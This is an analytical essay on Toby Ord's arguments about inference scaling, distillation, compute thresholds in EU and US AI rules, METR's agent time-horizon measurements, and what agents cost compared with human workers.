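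DeepMind used this method to build AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The program's neural network was given a Go position and estimated how likely a skilled player was to choose each move and who would win. It started with random weights and no knowledge of the game. DeepMind amplified it by adding a search through possible moves and replies, which called on the network thousands of times. The combination played better than the network alone but took far more computation to run. In the distillation step, after the combination had played 25,000 games against itself, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had favoured and the winners of the games. Adding the search to the improved network produced a still better player, and the cycle began again.

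Within 72 hours AlphaGo Zero could beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. It levelled off after 40 days, 29 million games and roughly 1,160 cycles. Ord gives these Elo ratings, on a scale where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every loss:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
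| Best human players | low 3,000s |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | 3,055 |

Ord stresses that the network by itself had reached about the level of a human professional. But it was still more than 2,000 points below the full system. Distillation made each search far more productive but didn't replace search, so a company that copied the method might still have to pay for long reasoning to get superhuman results.

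With a language model, a company would start from something like GPT-4o, amplify it with long chains of reasoning, and train a new model to give the same answers without the reasoning. If each cycle took much less time than a new pre-training run, AI could improve much faster, and transformative AI would come sooner. Ord didn't know whether this would work. The gains might run out after a few cycles, each new model might have to be much larger than the last, or the engineering might take years. Most human work also lacks the unambiguous winner that a game of Go has. He thought the method might succeed in mathematics and programming but fail elsewhere.

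If it did work, outsiders might not find out. A lab could take its best model through many cycles before releasing anything, while the public and politicians judged AI by older products. They would have less reason to support new rules, and the eventual release would be more of a shock. Governments also couldn't tell whether timelines were shortening enough to need emergency measures. Ord therefore wanted companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them soon.

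### What Ord changed in October 2025

GovAI published a revised, more cautious version that October, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). Ord had written in February that inference scaling was "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds, but now wrote that it would "complicate" the strategy. He expected inference scaling to make open weights, and protecting closed ones, only "somewhat" less important. He also added a case his original argument about weights had left out, in which someone needs high performance on a few tasks, such as finding out how to get a chemical or biological weapon. Inference scaling gives that person more models to choose from.

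Ord now argued that regulators needn't abandon compute thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still be those trained with the most compute, and these also benefit from extra inference. Earlier that year he had told 80,000 Hours that he didn't think the problem could be overcome. The new argument is sound if regulators mainly want to monitor the most capable models. It is weaker where a fixed level of ability is dangerous, since smaller models will eventually reach that level with enough inference.

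On other points he became more pessimistic. In the interview he had hoped governments could still exert control by requiring cloud companies to know who their customers are. In October he wrote that such rules, along with data-centre monitoring and chip export controls, would probably be less effective once more firms could supply the compute. He also noted that nobody had yet seen a lab use iterated distillation and amplification successfully on language models, which "should give pause" about its usefulness.

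### How the rules count inference

EU law already covers much of the inference that companies use in training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point to a recital in the AI Act under which cumulative training compute includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. But a company that distills one model into another doesn't have to count the compute that trained the parent model. A company that distilled each generation into a fresh model could apparently restart much of the count every time, though it would still have to count the compute used to produce that generation's training data.

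Ord overstated the limits of the EU threshold when he wrote that it requires oversight only once a company places a model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies must notify the Commission while they are still developing a model with systemic risk. But the guidelines apply this requirement to models that a company intends to sell in the EU, so a lab might argue that it doesn't cover a purely internal model.

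Inference at deployment doesn't count towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but it matters once a model has crossed it. Companies can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must consider the computing resources available at inference time when they assess a model's risks. If more inference materially changes what the model can do, and this undermines their case that its risks are acceptable, they must update their report to the EU's AI Office. If they make the change deliberately, they must finish the new assessment before customers get the new version. Signatories also describe how they intend to develop the model over the next six months, which is close to the disclosure Ord asked for. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists adjusting inference compute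 among the ways that signatories can avoid underestimating a model's capabilities in tests.

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, describes the EU, US and British thresholds as "silent" on inference in *Beyond Training* (2026). This is accurate for the thresholds but omits the Code's requirements for models above them. The real gap is for models like Ord's original example, a 10^24 FLOP model with a great deal of inference. The Commission can designate such a model based on its capabilities, but someone has to notice it first. California has less room to adapt, because SB 53 identifies companies by training compute and revenue, and Ord says the state could not switch to a capabilities test under the law as passed.

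Some experts want to raise the EU's threshold because so many models now exceed it. The Code's chairs had drafted its safety chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that 10^25 FLOP might soon no longer be a suitable threshold, in a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an earlier paper by Ansari, cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. That would exempt many ordinary models from the rules. But by Ord's conversion, a model just below the new threshold could match one trained with ten times as much compute by using about 27 times the inference.

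Ansari treats thresholds as a useful first filter and looks for controls on inference to supplement them. Of the 20 controls he examines, 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Goemans and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could look more closely at a customer when a surge in inference coincides with signs of dangerous content. They doubt that misuse would always need enough inference to be noticeable, and privacy law is another obstacle. They also propose rules for whole companies instead of individual models, an approach Ord thought the new secrecy might justify. These rules would require a company to conduct an internal review before deploying a model with much longer reasoning, but they would not cover model weights that are already public.

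### How the predictions have fared

The evidence on open weights fits the view of Goemans and colleagues better than Ord's. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, needed only about twice the tokens to overtake a leading closed model on some tests. Ord predicted that inference costs would make open weights matter less, not that the gap between open and closed models would widen. But anyone who can afford those costs can now compete with the best closed models on some tasks, and no company can revoke their access.

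Companies kept building huge data centres after Ord's essay, and within months xAI had used 200,000 GPUs for Grok 4. Ord had predicted otherwise because he assumed that most new compute would go into deployment, but companies have also been scaling up reinforcement learning. The continued building therefore counts more against his scenario than against his reasoning.

Any shortage of copies may not last long. In the February essay, written less than two years after GPT-4's release, Ord suggested that leading companies might already have 100 times the effective compute of the first data centres able to serve GPT-4, counting better algorithms as well as more chips. If effective compute kept growing at that pace, about two years of growth would offset a 100-fold increase in inference per answer.

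Ord's concern about hidden models has held up best. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and that it would not release anything as strong at mathematics for several months. Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal result the same month, with a version of Gemini that was not yet public. There is no evidence that iterated distillation produced either model, and a lab can hold back a model however it was trained. But people outside the two companies learned what these models could do only when the companies chose to publish the results.

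## How long AI agents can work, and at what cost

To replace a worker, an AI agent has to complete hours or days of connected steps without going wrong, and scores on short questions poorly predict whether it can. Since 2025 many researchers have judged agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Ord used the best-known of these measurements to ask why agents fail more often as tasks get longer and how much companies pay for each gain in task length.

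### METR's time horizons

The measurements come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled people doing them. They then gave the same tasks to AI agents and fitted a curve of how each agent's success rate falls as the human time rises. An agent's time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%, so a one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

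Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had been doubling about every seven months. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success but only 15 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon was growing at almost exactly the same rate, which suggested to Ord that agents would reach 80% success on a task about 14 months after reaching 50%.

Progress has since sped up. At the old rate, the best horizon would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. In METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Models did much worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom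 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (May 2025), Ord proposed a very simple explanation for the falling success rates. He borrowed it from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far. If it stays constant throughout a task, then

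S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and T50 is the 50% horizon. Radioactive atoms decay by the same law, so T50 is the agent's half-life, measured in human working time.

Under this formula, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day job therefore has only a 25% chance of finishing a two-day job, because it has to succeed on both days.

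The formula also implies that the horizon at 80% reliability should be about a third of the horizon at 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The 99% horizon should be about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, and each further nine of reliability (99.9%, and so on) divides it by ten. With horizons doubling every seven months, Ord expected agents to reach a given task length at 99% reliability about four years after they reached it at 50%. At METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be less than two years.

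Ord thought the constant hazard rate offered a clue to how agents fail. It is what one would expect if a long task were a chain of subtasks and the agent had to get every one right. It would also suggest that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. The people in METR's study seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant rate therefore predicts 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

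Ord was cautious about that comparison. A group of strong and weak workers will show a falling hazard rate even if each person's rate is constant, because the weak ones tend to fail early and leave mostly strong ones working. A mixture of easy and hard tasks has the same effect on an agent's results. He also left open whether the agents' curve would hold up in a formal statistical test, and whether it applied to other kinds of work.

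### Hamilton's reanalysis

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton (2026) ran such a test on METR's data, using a curve that lets the hazard rate change during a task. This is the Weibull curve:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

When k is 1, the formula is the same as Ord's. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Better models had lower hazard rates throughout the task, but their k was no closer to the human value than weaker models' was.

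Ord accepted the correction within two weeks, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The consistency across models persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter will always fit at least as well. He took 0.6 as the typical value for agents, which is the bottom of Hamilton's range. The difference is easiest to see for a worker, human or AI, with a 50% horizon of one hour:

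| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Human (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 15-minute task | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Success on a two-hour task | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success on an eight-hour task | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

The correction raises an agent's chance of finishing a full day's work from almost zero to about 1 in 11, but it shortens the tasks the agent can do 99% of the time to a few seconds. The last figure in the human column can't be right, since people can do plenty of one-second tasks without failing 1% of the time. A curve fitted to tasks of minutes and hours is a poor guide to such short ones. The 99% horizon for agents is also sensitive to the value used, rising from 3 seconds to 33 with 0.9 instead of 0.6.

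The choice of curve matters just as much. METR uses a log-logistic curve. Hamilton found that it fitted better for seven models and the Weibull fitted better for the other seven, with the log-logistic slightly ahead overall. Both curves imply that the hazard rate eventually falls on long tasks, so Ord's correction doesn't depend on which is right. But he estimates that the log-logistic makes the 99% horizon 20 times longer, or about a minute in the example above. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, and he calls the 99% horizon "deeply uncertain".

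More of the same data wouldn't help much, because the curves nearly coincide in the middle, where most of the information lies. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 tasks to tell them apart at very low failure rates. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

It is also unclear why the hazard rate falls. Hamilton took it as a sign that agents overcome problems as they go, though less well than people do. Ord's point about mixtures offers another explanation, and METR's results for GPT-5 support it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its 50% success rate therefore depends largely on the mix of tasks, and the hazard rate could fall even if GPT-5 never recovered from a mistake.

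### What the tasks leave out

All of this analysis depends on METR's tasks, which critics have questioned. Nathan Witkin argued in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* (January 2026) that the tasks were unrealistic and that the sample of people who timed them was small and biased. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that leading models had reached in 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could train for them, perhaps unintentionally.

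METR accepts much of this. One of the original study's main authors wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that many people overstate the precision of the horizons and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most work, and agents did worse on messier tasks. The people METR timed also had little context for each task, as a new freelancer would, so an experienced employee might have needed less time. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

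Two other critics, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reanalysed the data on the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged collection in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human timings and relied on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian also found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. None of the smooth curves above allows for this flat stretch in difficulty.

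The growth rate is more certain than the time horizon of any one model. In a November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that treating the human times differently changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend would also be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, but the public data can't show whether it did. Horizon estimates had also become very imprecise as models became too capable for the older tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

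### The hourly cost of an agent

Horizons also don't measure cost. METR lets agents use as much compute as they need to perform their best, so a longer horizon could partly reflect a bigger budget. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked how the hourly cost of AI agents was changing. He defined it as the cost of attempting a task at the agent's 50% horizon, divided by the hours a person would need for that task. If horizons and task costs both triple each year, the hourly cost stays the same. If task costs grow faster, the record-breaking agents become less competitive with people. Ord compared these agents to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible but not what is practical.

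Ord used a METR chart that shows how an agent's horizon grows with the budget for each task. He couldn't rely on METR's total spending, because METR often kept running agents long after they had stopped improving. Human engineers cost about $120 an hour however long the task is, but an agent's horizon at first grows faster than its budget, then more slowly, and finally hardly at all. Ord marked a "sweet spot" on each curve, where the hourly cost is lowest, and a "saturation point", where a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

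At their sweet spots, the agents cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for o3. Near its limit, Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour, and GPT-5 rose from $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the human rate, and still failed half the time. Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and near their limits. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical uses would fall further behind METR's trend.

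He warned that the sample was small and that the figures for OpenAI's models looked too high. METR had estimated those figures from the prices of o1, an especially expensive model. Without o3 and GPT-5, the evidence of a rise is much weaker.

### Cost as a share of human wages

Critics replied that an agent naturally uses more compute on a longer task, just as a person charges more for it. They saw rising costs as a problem only if the costs grew faster than what a person would charge. Ord's hourly rate already adjusts for this, so the dispute is over whether he measured the ratio of agent to human cost correctly.

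One critic argued that Ord's method overstated agents' hourly costs by between 9 and 64 times, depending on the model. Ord took the budget GPT-5 needed to reach a horizon of about two hours on METR's chart and divided it by those two hours. But that budget had to be large enough for tasks of 4 to 16 hours, because a few successes on very long tasks can raise an agent's whole fitted curve. In the critic's data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29.

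Measured directly, successful runs near each model's horizon cost about 3% of the human cost, with no upward trend. Because successful runs may be unusually cheap, the critic also counted any run that exceeded a spending limit as a failure. Horizons still doubled about every three months with the limit at 1/32 of the human cost. For METR's software tasks, this is strong evidence against Ord's prediction that affordable agents would fall steadily behind the best ones.

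At 3% of the human price, an employer could also afford about 33 attempts at each task. An agent with a one-hour horizon would then be cheaper than a person on tasks of up to about five hours if its hazard rate were constant, or up to about 15 hours if k were 0.6. These estimates assume that the employer can recognise failures cheaply and that each attempt has an independent chance of success. GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its horizon, which suggests that attempts often aren't independent.

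Ord has conceded part of the argument. Another critic wanted to separate harmless inference scaling from the problematic kind, and Ord told him he was "on to something" but hadn't yet found the dividing line. Ord pointed out that a new model can be better than its predecessor at every budget and still cost more per hour at its sweet spot. He also agreed that METR's curves show how an agent does when someone cuts off its run early, not the best it could do for the money, since an agent that knew its budget might have worked differently.

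### How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning

Ord had made a related argument about reasoning models in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, an essay in *The Scaling Series*. He separated the gains from RL at a fixed answer length from the gains from reasoning for longer, about 30 times longer in one example. He estimated that the longer reasoning accounted for 82%, 63% and 92% of the gains on three benchmarks.

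The point about longer tasks matters less here. A benchmark's questions stay the same, so a person's cost of answering them does too, and 30 times the reasoning means 30 times the cost relative to a human. But inference could produce most of the gain while raising the cost of an answer from 0.1% to only 3% of what a person would charge.

The percentages also depend on how one divides the credit between RL and inference. Without the RL, the model couldn't have made good use of the longer chains, so most of the gain needed both. Ord counts that joint gain as inference, which makes sense for working out running costs but doesn't show that RL contributed only 18%, 37% and 8%.

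### When people become better value

In July 2026 METR (2026) compared more directly what agents and people achieve for the same money. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Estimates from two prolific contributors implied that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 in wages. METR then had six agents try to improve on a record from March and estimated the budget at which a person would have made as much progress.

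These budgets ranged from nothing to $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but at $2,500 for each 1%, even a $3,000 budget corresponds to a gain of only a little over 1%. The agent was better value than a person only up to that budget.

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thought a better setup could make them much cheaper. It didn't expect the savings to change the budgets dramatically, because the agents had largely stopped finding improvements. This matches the flattening that Ord saw in METR's earlier chart, but on this problem the agents ran out of ideas while more compute was still affordable. METR tested the agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either would alone.
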